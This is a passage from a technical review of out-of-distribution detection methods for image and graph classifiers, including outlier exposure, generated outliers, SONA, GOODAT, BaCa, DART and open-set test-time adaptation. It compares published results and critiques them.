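Suppose $m_{\mathrm{in}} = -8$ and $m_{\mathrm{out}} = -4$. An ID input with an energy of −6 has a penalty of 4, and an outlier with an energy of −7 has a penalty of 9. Inputs on the correct side of their margin have no penalty. The right margins depend on the model because energy has no fixed scale. Shah set $m_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the original classifier's median energies on held-out ID images and held-out outliers, respectively.

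In an experiment with apple leaves, Shah trained a model on 8,527 leaf photographs and 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the five leaf classes, and the AUROC on three kinds of image that were not in the training data.

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, softmax confidence | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
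| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier. For the last row, Shah added a sixth class to a network with general ImageNet weights and trained it on leaves and outliers together. Shah leaves this result out of the comparison because the method has access to labelled outliers. That seems too strict, since Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers. Adding a sixth class was the simplest method and did best here, so it's worth trying when the ID classes are this narrow.

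Shah also tested a method called WOODS, which needs no clean set of outliers. It learns from a mixture of unlabelled ID and OOD images, like those a deployed system might collect. WOODS trains the model to reject as many of these images as possible while limiting false alarms and classification errors on known ID images. AUROC ranged from 76.2% to 87.4%, and accuracy fell to 91.6%. About half of the mixture was OOD, probably a much larger share than most live systems would collect.

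### Do the outliers resemble the test?

Outlier Exposure has produced some of the best results on small image benchmarks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that much of this success comes from using training outliers that resemble the test outliers. If so, these results are weaker evidence of how a detector will handle unexpected inputs.

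The researchers, based at the University of Hong Kong and Oxford, first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 miscellaneous images as outliers. This raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%. They then used a ResNet-50 on larger images, with the largest logit as the score. Most of the OOD images in these tests showed new classes of the same general kind as the ID classes, such as unfamiliar bird species. The outliers came from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC for the easy and hard versions of each test, separated by a slash.

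| New classes to detect | No outliers | Places as outliers | YFCC15M as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 80.3 / 75.1% | 82.4 / 75.6% | 79.4 / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3% | 79.2 / 73.8% | 75.2 / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2% | 91.0 / 78.7% | 84.0 / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6% | 88.4 / 79.2% | 74.2 / 66.6% |

Outlier Exposure helped slightly in one case and otherwise made detection worse. To see why, Wang and colleagues measured the average distance from the features of each OOD image to those of its nearest training outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew, and a second measure of the difference between the datasets showed the same pattern. For OOD images from the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours among all the training images were outliers, but this was not consistently true for the larger benchmarks.

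On the easy aircraft test, replacing Places with YFCC15M as the source of outliers lowered AUROC by 14 points, which is good evidence that the choice of outliers matters. The outliers' resemblance to the test data may not explain all of the difference, because YFCC15M's 15 million web photographs probably include many birds, cars and aircraft from the ID classes. Training on those as outliers would make the classifier less confident about inputs it should accept.

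Results from Yoon and colleagues fit the objection. They trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. Compared with softmax confidence on an ordinary network, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% on near-OOD images but lowered it from 90.1% to 89.0% on far-OOD images.

Shah's results suggest otherwise, since using 1,600 images of assorted objects as outliers greatly improved the detection of cars, textures and flowers. But when every ID image shows an apple leaf, almost any other object is a useful outlier. The objection probably matters most for a classifier with many varied classes, where a random outlier is unlikely to be near any class's boundary. An operator who knows which OOD inputs to expect should choose outliers that resemble them, then also test the detector on different kinds of input.

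Training can also change which score works best. Adding ReAct to the energy score cut the average AUROC from 98.6% to 84.5% on Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers, but only from 94.5% to 93.5% on the ordinary network.

### Generating outliers in feature space

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS; Du et al., 2022) generates outliers instead of collecting them. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each ID class and samples low-probability points from these distributions. During training, the classifier also learns to separate these points from real ID features by their energy. VOS needs labelled ID data. Sampling feature vectors takes far less computation than generating images.

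The density of a normal distribution falls as the Mahalanobis distance from its mean grows. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (2, 0) has 61% of the density at the class average, while (0, 2) has only 0.03%. VOS would therefore be far more likely to use (0, 2) as an outlier. But if the features aren't normally distributed, some low-density points may lie where real ID inputs are common, and others may be too far from those inputs to help train the classifier much. This is a real concern because Sun and colleagues' tests rejected normality for ImageNet features.

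*GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible generator for nodes in a graph. It starts with an untrained GNN and alternates between two steps. First, the generator learns to imitate the GNN's features for ID nodes. Then the generator stays fixed while the GNN learns to classify the real nodes and to separate their energy from that of the imitations. This moves the real features away from the imitations, which come to act as outliers. The steps then repeat with the new features.

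GOLD needs no outliers, and scoring takes no longer than with comparable detectors because the generator is used only in training. Its largest reported improvement across five datasets cut FPR95 from 33.6% to 1.8%, but this may not be typical. The method depends on the generator's imitations of ID features being imperfect or out of date, because no detector could separate exact copies of the current features from the real ones.

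### Generating outliers as images

SONA, a method by Yoon and colleagues, edits ID images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Given a picture of a barn, SONA adds a random amount of noise to a compressed version of the image, then removes the noise while steering the result towards a label outside the ID classes, such as "airliner". This is meant to replace the barn but keep some of its surroundings, so that the classifier has to attend to the object.

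At each step, SONA compares the model's noise estimate with and without a label. Let $\psi_{\mathrm{ID}}$ be the difference that the original label makes and $\psi_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ the difference that the new label makes. A mask $M_S$ marks the places where a label makes the most difference, which should contain the object. Another mask, $M_N$, marks the places where the original label makes the least. SONA then steers the image with

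$$\Delta = -M_S^{\mathrm{ID}}\,\psi_{\mathrm{ID}} + M_N\,\psi_{\mathrm{ID}} + M_S^{\mathrm{OOD}}(1 - M_N)\,\psi_{\mathrm{OOD}}$$

The three terms remove the barn, preserve its surroundings and add the airliner without painting over the preserved areas. The classifier then trains with the Outlier Exposure loss and an extra term that reduces the information shared between the features of an original image and those of its edited version. At test time, the OOD score is energy.

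Yoon and colleagues trained the ImageNet-200 classifier from scratch but fine-tuned an existing classifier for ImageNet-1K. The table compares AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images. DreamOOD also generates outliers with a diffusion model, but starts from random noise and a text prompt instead of from an ID image.

| Method | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
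|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 84.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| VOS | 82.5% | 91.0% | 78.3% | 91.2% |
| DreamOOD | 80.6% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 92.5% |
| SONA | 88.4% | 95.9% | 85.3% | 94.8% |

On ImageNet-200, VOS did no better than plain energy on near-OOD images, and DreamOOD did worse, so SONA's lead of about six points over VOS is substantial. NPOS, another method that generates outliers in feature space, reached 94.5% on far-OOD images but only 79.4% on near-OOD ones. SONA's near-OOD advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where SONA reached 84.1% and the nearest-neighbours score, which needs no training, reached 83.3%.

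Classification accuracy changed little. On ImageNet-200 it was 86.4% for the ordinary network, 86.2% for VOS, 85.8% for DreamOOD and 86.6% for SONA. On ImageNet-1K, SONA raised it from 76.2% to 76.9%, while DreamOOD lowered it to 75.4%.

SONA also partly answers the objection about overlap. Its ImageNet-200 outliers used labels from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which might resemble the near-OOD test classes. When Yoon and colleagues took the labels from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, AUROC fell by only about one point, to 87.3% on near-OOD images and 94.7% on far-OOD images, so the detector evidently doesn't depend much on the ImageNet labels. But Stable Diffusion itself was trained on a vast collection of images that may include objects like those in the tests. An operator can use SONA without collecting outliers, but only where a suitable image generator exists, which may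 rule out CT scans.

Generating the outliers can take far more compute than the fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues generated 200,000 images in 8.1 hours on eight A40 GPUs, or about 65 GPU-hours. They generate one outlier per training image, so at the same rate the 1.28 million images for ImageNet-1K would take about 415 GPU-hours. The fine-tuning took eight GPU-hours, though on faster GPUs.

Outliers generated as images can be reused across classifiers with different backbones, though each classifier still needs its own training run. An operator with five classifiers for the same classes could generate one set of outliers, use it to fine-tune all five, and use it again after each update. VOS samples outliers in a particular network's feature space, so it has to sample new ones for each network.

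### Fine-tuning in 50 steps

An operator can also make crude outliers with very little work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*, cut each ID image into patches, rearrange the patches at random and shuffle the colour channels. The new images keep much of the original texture but have no recognisable object. They then fine-tune a trained classifier on these images with an Outlier Exposure loss, for only 50 steps on ImageNet.

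Their optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights $w$ at which the loss stays low even after a small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of $10w^2$ around its minimum and another has a loss of $w^2$. Both reach zero, but changing the weight by 0.5 raises the loss to 2.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the optimiser favours the flatter solution. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient again there and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. Zhang and colleagues hope that a flatter solution will work better on outliers that differ from those in training.

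On a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning with shuffled images and a sharpness-aware optimiser reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 71.0% to 45.5%. Most of the improvement came from the shuffled images, which served as outliers. Ordinary gradient descent with the same images reached 50.5%, about 80% of the improvement, while the sharpness-aware optimiser without them left FPR95 at 71.4%.

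Accuracy depends on which weights the optimiser perturbs. Zhang and colleagues perturb only the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside the network. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the ResNetv2-101 and lowered it by 0.8 points on a vision transformer. Perturbing all the weights lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the ResNetv2-101 and reduced it to 0.8% on the transformer.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 compares the short fine-tune with a long one. Energy on the original VGG11 network had an average FPR95 of 46.5%. Outlier Exposure with real outliers reduced this to 22.4% after 100 passes through the data, which took 848 seconds. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning with shuffled images reduced it to 26.9% after 300 steps, which took 19 seconds, so it achieved 81% of Outlier Exposure's improvement in about 2% of the time.

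The average is flattering, though. The table shows FPR95 on each OOD dataset.

| OOD dataset | Energy | Short fine-tune, shuffled images | Outlier Exposure, real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.1% | 44.2% | 13.6% |
| Textures | 47.0% | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| Places | 51.7% | 46.2% | 36.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 18.5% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 53.0% | 10.7% | 29.6% |
| iSUN | 55.4% | 13.5% | 24.6% |

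Over 70% of the short fine-tune's improvement came from iSUN and the resized LSUN images. *OpenOOD v1.5* dropped the resized LSUN images because of obvious artefacts. On house numbers, textures and places, the fine-tune gained four to nine points, compared with 16 to 40 for Outlier Exposure. When Zhang and colleagues used real outliers in their method, the average fell to 20.9%, slightly better than Outlier Exposure. This suggests that good outliers matter more than long training.

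The ImageNet results also depend on the outliers. FPR95 fell by 50 points on textures but by only 9 on places. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the shuffled images not looking like scenes. They also found that fine-tuning for too long made detection worse.

Better scoring formulas are worth trying before fine-tuning. On the same ResNetv2-101, ASH had an FPR95 of 31.4% without training, well below the 45.5% for energy after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered ASH's FPR95 only to 28.0%.

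The method can also fail badly on a common type of network. Zhang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with BatchNorm, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of images, and another with GroupNorm, which normalises each image separately. Fine-tuning reduced the FPR95 of energy from 56.3% to 43.2% with GroupNorm but raised it from 57.8% to 78.7% with BatchNorm. The cause is unclear, though outliers in the training batches may distort BatchNorm's statistics. Standard ResNets use BatchNorm, so this seriously limits how widely the method works.

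A short fine-tune is most likely to match longer training when the outliers are informative and the existing features already separate them from ID inputs. SONA's one-hour fine-tune on ImageNet-1K beat softmax confidence by nine points on near-OOD images, while training from scratch on ImageNet-200 gained five. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but fine-tuning doesn't seem to have reduced the method's gains. Another method, AugDelete, retrains only the final layer. If the features of OOD and ID inputs coincide, as those of dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' experiment, retraining the final layer can't separate them, and even 50 steps on the whole network may be too few.

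## Learning from the test inputs themselves

Test-time methods learn to detect OOD inputs after deployment, rather than before it, using the incoming inputs in place of training data. This suits an operator who has a working model but no training set. Because the inputs are unlabelled, each method starts by guessing which are ID and which are OOD, then learns from that guess.

### How GOODAT masks a graph

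GOODAT provisionally labels every test graph as ID, then searches each graph for the part that best supports this label. Only ID graphs should contain a part that supports it well, so GOODAT uses the search result as the OOD score.

The search uses two masks. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $d$ features per node, the feature mask $M_X$ has $n \times d$ entries and the edge mask $M_A$ has $n \times n$. Multiplying entry by entry splits the graph $G$ into a subgraph $Z$ and a remainder $Z'$:

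$$Z = (X \odot M_X,\; A \odot M_A), \qquad Z' = (X - X \odot M_X,\; A - A \odot M_A)$$

An edge with a mask value of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an edge in $Z$ and 0.2 of an edge in $Z'$. The mask can't create an edge, because a missing edge is a zero in $A$. The frozen GNN encodes $G$, $Z$ and $Z'$, and gradient descent changes only the masks. A molecule with 25 atoms and 10 features per atom needs 875 mask values, while a graph with 1,000 nodes needs over a million.

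Wang and colleagues base the search on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what matters for its label $Y$:

$$\max_Z\; I(Z, Y) - \alpha\, I(Z, G)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The subgraph should reveal a lot about the label and little else about the graph, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two goals.

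This principle motivates GOODAT but can't explain why it works. GOODAT gives every graph the same label, and a constant label carries no information, so $I(Z, Y)$ is zero whatever the masks are. The explanation has to come from the losses that GOODAT minimises.

The subgraph loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log q(Y \mid Z) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(Z \mid G)\,\|\,\phi(Z)\big]$$

Here $q(Y \mid Z)$ is the estimated probability of the ID label given the encoded subgraph. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoded subgraph departs from a generic distribution $\phi$. Penalizing this divergence limits how much detail the encoded subgraph can carry. If $\alpha = 0.2$, a subgraph with a probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.5 has a loss of 0.21, and one with a probability of 0.3 and a divergence of 1 has a loss of 1.40.

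The masked-graph loss applies the opposite pressure to the remainder:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \log q(Y \mid Z') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(Z' \mid G)\,\|\,\phi(Z')\big]$$

It falls when the remainder gives little support to the ID label, so the search can't leave useful evidence behind. It has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the number of fitting steps could matter.

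The separating loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ treats the encodings of $Z$ and $Z'$ as two correlated normal variables and penalises pairs of values that are likely to occur together. With standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the density is 0.094 at (1, 1) and 0.025 at (1, −1). Minimising the loss therefore favours the second pair and pushes the two parts of the graph towards different encodings.

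GOODAT fits the masks to the sum of the three losses and then uses $\mathcal{L}_s$ alone as the OOD score. Fitting lowers $\mathcal{L}_s$ for OOD graphs too, because GOODAT also labels them as ID, so detection works only if their scores fall less than those of ID graphs. For example, if fitting lowers an ID graph's score from 1.0 to 0.2 and an OOD graph's score from 1.2 to 0.7, the gap widens. If the OOD graph's score falls to 0.1 instead, the ranking reverses.

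### What GOODAT's experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested GOODAT with a frozen GIN on the ten dataset pairs used for GOOD-D. The table shows AUROC with all three losses and with some of them removed.

| ID / OOD data | $\mathcal{L}_s$ only | $\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_m$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZR / COX2 | 39.10% | 83.06% | 82.16% |
| PTC-MR / MUTAG | 67.49% | 81.83% | 81.84% |
| AIDS / DHFR | 72.28% | 96.33% | 96.43% |
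| ENZYMES / PROTEIN | 61.55% | 65.67% | 66.29% |
| IMDB-M / IMDB-B | 79.01% | 79.02% | 79.03% |
| Tox21 / SIDER | 68.89% | 68.92% | 68.92% |
| FreeSolv / ToxCast | 68.58% | 68.77% | 68.83% |
| BBBP / BACE | 65.20% | 76.65% | 77.07% |
| ClinTox / LIPO | 56.50% | 63.25% | 62.46% |
| Esol / MUV | 55.70% | 85.90% | 85.91% |
| Mean | 63.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The subgraph loss alone did worse than chance on BZR, as one would expect if fitting made the OOD graphs look more familiar than the ID ones. Adding the masked-graph loss raised the mean by over 13 points. Adding the separating loss to the other two did not improve the mean. Wang and colleagues note that all three losses together gave the best result on eight of the ten pairs, but several of these wins were by 0.01 points.

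On Tox21, every combination of losses gave an AUROC between 68.87% and 68.92%. The choice of losses evidently had almost no effect, so most of the signal probably came from the frozen GNN rather than from what the masks learned.

GOODAT beat all 13 baselines on eight pairs. On BZR and IMDB-M, it lost to a Mahalanobis score on features from InfoGraph, a GNN trained without class labels. The baselines also include GTrans, a test-time method for improving predictions, and two versions of AAGOD, for which Wang and colleagues had published figures on only five pairs. These two versions were fairly weak. On those five pairs, the better of the two on each pair averaged 67.5%, compared with 74.7% for GOODAT and 81.4% for another AAGOD version, fitted to a GCL network.

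A more important omission is GOOD-D, whose test protocol the experiments follow. Its full version averaged 80.7% on the ten pairs and its simpler version 78.7%, compared with GOODAT's 76.9%. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists published results side by side, and the simpler version of GOOD-D leads GOODAT on seven of the ten pairs. A gap of two to four points may be acceptable to someone who has no training data, but it means GOODAT's results don't show that learning at test time detects OOD graphs better than training a detector does.

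The test conditions were also favourable. GOODAT learned from the same test graphs that it then scored, and half of them were OOD. It used no labels, so an operator could do the same with incoming graphs, but few operators would receive equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs. The proportion of OOD graphs could affect the scores because, although each graph has its own mask, GOODAT averages the loss over all the graphs and also learns $\phi$ from them.

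GOODAT's results were weaker on 15 anomaly-detection datasets, where the anomalies come from a minority class or a known abnormal class. It had the best average rank among eight methods, but its mean AUROC was 66.0%, and it did worse than chance on NCI1 and COLLAB.

Wang and colleagues call GOODAT "lightweight", but they report no running times. Suppose fitting takes 50 steps, an invented figure. Each step encodes both $Z$ and $Z'$ and computes gradients, so one graph would need roughly as much compute as 200 forward passes. Every query repeats this computation, so the break-even calculation should include it, and an operator should measure it before assuming that avoiding a training run saves compute.

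### Keeping reference examples from the stream

BaCa, proposed by Hou and colleagues, corrects an existing OOD score rather than fitting a mask to each graph. It does this by comparing the new graph with two dictionaries of reference examples, one apparently ID and the other apparently OOD. Both dictionaries change as new batches arrive.

The starting score $S_{\mathrm{pre}}$ comes from the frozen GNN, and BaCa uses it to split each batch into an ID group and an OOD group. It then estimates a graphon for the graphs in each group. A graphon is a table of edge probabilities: its entry $W(x, y)$ is the probability of an edge between a node of type $x$ and a node of type $y$. BaCa mixes pairs of graphons from the same group,

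$$W_s = \lambda W_i + (1-\lambda) W_j$$

and samples new graphs from the result. If two graphons give an edge probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an equal mixture gives it 0.5. The sampled graphs fill gaps between the real ones, and their encodings become candidates for the dictionaries.

Each dictionary is a fixed-length queue meant to keep the examples nearest the boundary between ID and OOD. The update rule, as Hou and colleagues describe it, doesn't quite do this. In the OOD queue, the front element is closest to the boundary, and a new candidate enters only if its OOD score is higher than the front element's. If the queue holds scores of 5, 6 and 7, for example, and a candidate at 8 replaces the 5, the queue moves away from the boundary, and further updates continue the drift. Elsewhere they write that the queue should collect the lowest-scoring OOD examples, which would require the opposite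 rule. Anyone reimplementing BaCa should check the released code.

To score a graph, BaCa finds the five most relevant entries in each dictionary and combines them with an attention layer, a small set of learned weights that decides how much each entry counts. The final score is

$$S = S_{\mathrm{pre}} + \beta\,(S_{\mathrm{out}} + S_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where $S_{\mathrm{out}}$ rises with similarity to the OOD dictionary and $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ falls with similarity to the ID dictionary. In a simplified example without the learned weights, two graphs both start at 2.0 and $\beta$ is 0.5. One has a similarity of 0.9 to the ID entries and 0.3 to the OOD entries, so its score falls to 1.7. For the other graph the similarities are the other way round, and its score rises to 2.3.

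BaCa trains the attention layer during use, with the dictionaries' predictions as labels. This needs gradients for the attention layer but not for the GNN. Comparing a graph with a dictionary of $l$ entries, each containing $d$ numbers, takes about $d \times l$ multiplications. Sampling $l$ graphs with $N$ nodes each takes about $l \times N^2$ random draws, so 100 graphs of 50 nodes need about 250,000.

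BaCa averaged 85.3% on the ten pairs, 8.4 points above GOODAT, and beat GOODAT on every one. Much of this lead comes from the starting point, though. Hou and colleagues trained their GNN with a contrastive loss, following GOOD-D, and used that same loss as $S_{\mathrm{pre}}$. This already gives a capable detector. On nine of the pairs, the starting score averaged 79.4%, compared with 75.9% for GOODAT and 84.1% for the full BaCa, so about two-fifths of the lead existed before BaCa added the dictionaries. (The nine exclude Esol, because its published starting result is identical to FreeSolv's, including the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error.)

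This also limits who can use BaCa as published. It needs no training data at test time, but an ordinary graph classifier has no contrastive loss to supply the starting score. The operator would have to use another score, such as energy, and the gains might differ. Hou and colleagues also chose BaCa's main settings by grid search, which is hard to repeat without labelled OOD graphs.

BaCa did comparatively badly when IMDB-M was the ID data and IMDB-B the OOD data. Both datasets contain film collaboration networks from the same source, and they differ mainly in how many genres their labels distinguish. Dictionaries built from such similar graphs can't separate the two datasets well, and it's debatable whether a detector should try to separate them.

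### Tracking two centres in a stream of images

DART keeps two average feature vectors instead of two dictionaries, and it adds 0.02% to the compute of a forward pass. Lee and colleagues designed it for cameras and similar systems, where a change in weather affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. A fixed reference from the training set can fail in these conditions. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, the nearest-neighbours score averaged an AUROC of 37.8% because the corruption made the ID images look unlike the stored ones.

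Under these shifts, the features of ID and OOD images both move, but their positions along the line joining the two averages still separate them fairly well. DART therefore tries to track both averages as they move.

For the first batch, it computes the softmax confidence of every image and splits the batch with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that puts the most variance between two groups. The average features of the groups become the ID centre $p^I$ and the OOD centre $p^O$. For each later image with features $z$, the score (reversed here so that higher means more likely OOD) is

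$$S(x) = \frac{\lVert z - p^I \rVert}{\lVert z - p^I \rVert + \lVert z - p^O \rVert}$$

An image at distance 2 from the ID centre and 6 from the OOD centre scores 0.25. With the distances swapped, it scores 0.75.

DART splits the new batch by these scores, again with Otsu's method, and discards images unusually far from their assigned centre. It then averages the features in each group to get $\hat p_t$ and moves the corresponding centre part of the way towards it:

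$$p_t = \alpha\, p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat p_t$$

With the default $\alpha = 0.8$, each batch moves a centre a fifth of the way towards that batch's estimate. DART does this separately for several layers of the network and averages their scores, because noise tends to damage features more in the later layers and blur tends to damage them more in the earlier ones.

The operator needs access to several layers' features and the softmax output, but not to gradients, labels or training data. The table compares DART's average AUROC with that of the best other method tested. The corrupted images include 15 types of severe noise, blur, weather and digital distortion.

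| ID data and network | Clean: DART | Clean: best other | Corrupted: DART | Corrupted: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RegNetY | 96.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 89.8% | 91.9% | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 94.3% | 91.1% | 68.6% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 88.0% | 91.5% | 81.3% | 73.4% |

DART had the lowest FPR95 in all eight comparisons but the highest AUROC in only four. OODD, which keeps a fixed dictionary of training features and a changing dictionary of apparently OOD features, had the highest AUROC in three of the other four. On ImageNet, OODD stores about 5.3 GB and adds 32% to the compute of a forward pass. DART needs much less memory and compute, and can run without the training set.

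Most of these tests used one OOD dataset at a time, which suits a method with a single OOD centre. When Lee and colleagues mixed two OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID data, AUROC stayed above 91%, but it fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five. The average of several very different groups may not lie near any of them, making it a poor reference point. Lee and colleagues argue that such mixtures are rare in practice, since a car's camera won't capture medical scans. That seems reasonable for a camera in a fixed setting but less so for a website that accepts any image.

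DART can also process images one at a time after a short warm-up. It assigns each image to the nearer centre and moves only that centre. With ImageNet as the ID data and photographs of places as the OOD data, AUROC was 96.3% with batches of 200. With single images, it fell to 76.1% after a warm-up of 200 images and to 51.8% after a warm-up of ten. On photographs of plants and animals, it fell only from 95.3% to 93.9% after the longer warm-up. Half of the warm-up images were OOD in every case.

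### When the model itself adapts

GOODAT, BaCa and DART leave the working model unchanged. Open-set test-time adaptation instead updates the model during use. It aims both to classify inputs from known classes better after a distribution shift and to reject inputs from unknown classes, but these aims can conflict.

Many of these methods build on Tent, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions, making them more confident. This often helps with a blurry photograph of a dog, but when the photograph shows an animal that isn't among the model's classes, the same update makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

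*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) evaluates both aims together on an equal mix of corrupted CIFAR-10 and corrupted house-number images. The last two columns of the table use an entropy threshold that maximises the average of the two figures. In those columns, an ID image counts as correct only if the model accepts it and classifies it correctly.

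| Method | ID accuracy, nothing rejected | AUROC | ID accuracy with threshold | OOD images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 66.1% | 78.5% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 65.2% | 89.5% |

SoTTA, which adapts only on confident predictions, had the best accuracy but the worst detection. UniEnt lowers prediction entropy on inputs that appear to be ID and raises it on those that appear to be OOD. It improved both accuracy and AUROC over the original model, so adaptation doesn't always worsen detection. However, rejecting 90% of OOD images still reduced UniEnt's ID accuracy from 84.6% to 65.2%.

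Detection was much worse at a larger scale. With corrupted ImageNet images as ID data and corrupted ImageNet-O images as OOD data, the original ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 43.5%. UniEnt reached 50.1%, about chance level. OSTTA more than doubled the original model's accuracy, from 18.2% to 38.3%, but its AUROC was 43.0%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the poor detection.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, trace part of the conflict to errors in deciding which inputs are ID, which UniEnt and similar methods must do first. Even with the best possible entropy threshold, this decision was correct for only 76.0% of inputs in the corrupted CIFAR-10 test and 67.1% in the ImageNet one. At that rate, about 21 inputs in an ImageNet batch of 64 would push the model in the wrong direction.

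Their explanation also involves the length of the feature vector. With a fixed final layer, a network can become more confident just by lengthening this vector. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the confidence is 73%. Doubling the length of the features gives logits of 4 and 2 and a confidence of 88%, with no new evidence for either class. Reducing entropy tends to lengthen the features of both ID and OOD inputs, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

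Zhao and colleagues therefore propose ROSETTA, which turns the features of apparently ID inputs towards the average direction of their predicted class and shortens the features of apparently OOD inputs. Added to Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10, it matched UniEnt's accuracy of 84.3% and had a higher AUROC, at 93.8% against 92.3%. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 48.0% against UniEnt's 47.5%, and its AUROC was 57.4% against 56.3%. These improvements are small, and some of the trade-off between accuracy and OOD detection remains. On CIFAR-10, adding the term that shortens OOD features raised AUROC by eight points but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

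Li and Shelhamer instead replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so that the model could assign a low probability to every class. In the CIFAR-10 test, this raised Tent's AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, the final layer had to be trained for the new output on the original training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use this method.

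### How a stream can mislead the detector

A post-hoc detector with fixed settings always gives the same input the same score. With test-time learning, the score can also depend on the other test inputs the detector has received, which creates several ways for it to fail.

The most ordinary case is a batch with almost no OOD inputs. Otsu's method always divides a batch into two groups, even if every image is ID. The more unusual ID images then form the "OOD" group and pull the OOD centre towards them. If this group's average stayed in the same place, the OOD centre would move 89% of the way there in ten batches with $\alpha = 0.8$. Updates are slower with $\alpha = 0.95$, but the centre would still move 40% of the way in ten batches and 92% in fifty.

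Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. DART's AUROC stayed between 93.9% and 97.0% when OOD images made up 20% to 80% of each batch, but dropped sharply when they made up 10%. Slower updates and a balanced start largely reversed that drop. They also kept AUROC at 89.2% when 1% of images were OOD, although FPR95 was 30.2%. These tests used streams of about 100 batches, so they don't show what happens after months with hardly any OOD inputs.

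A high proportion of OOD inputs also hurts performance. DART's AUROC fell to 84.7% when 90% of each batch was OOD. The harm can be greater when the model itself adapts, because its predictions on ordinary inputs also get worse. In Li and Shelhamer's ImageNet test, raising the OOD share from 25% to 75% cut SAR's accuracy from 29.6% to 18.4% on a ResNet with BatchNorm. Accuracy stayed at about 54% to 56% on a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately.

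Li and Shelhamer conclude that detection also gets consistently worse as the OOD share grows, but their own figures are mixed. UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6% as the share grew. They also tested bursts in which entire batches were OOD. As the model adapted during these bursts, its loss on the OOD inputs fell on average, which means it was growing more confident about images it should have rejected. The drop was small compared with the variation between measurements, so this result is only suggestive.

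Wrong labels can also reinforce themselves. If DART's two centres swap places, it labels ID images as OOD and then uses those labels in the next update. To catch this, DART computes a fresh ID average every tenth batch, using only softmax confidence. It swaps the centres if the ID centre is more than twice as far from this average as the OOD centre and also less similar to it in direction. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this check raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

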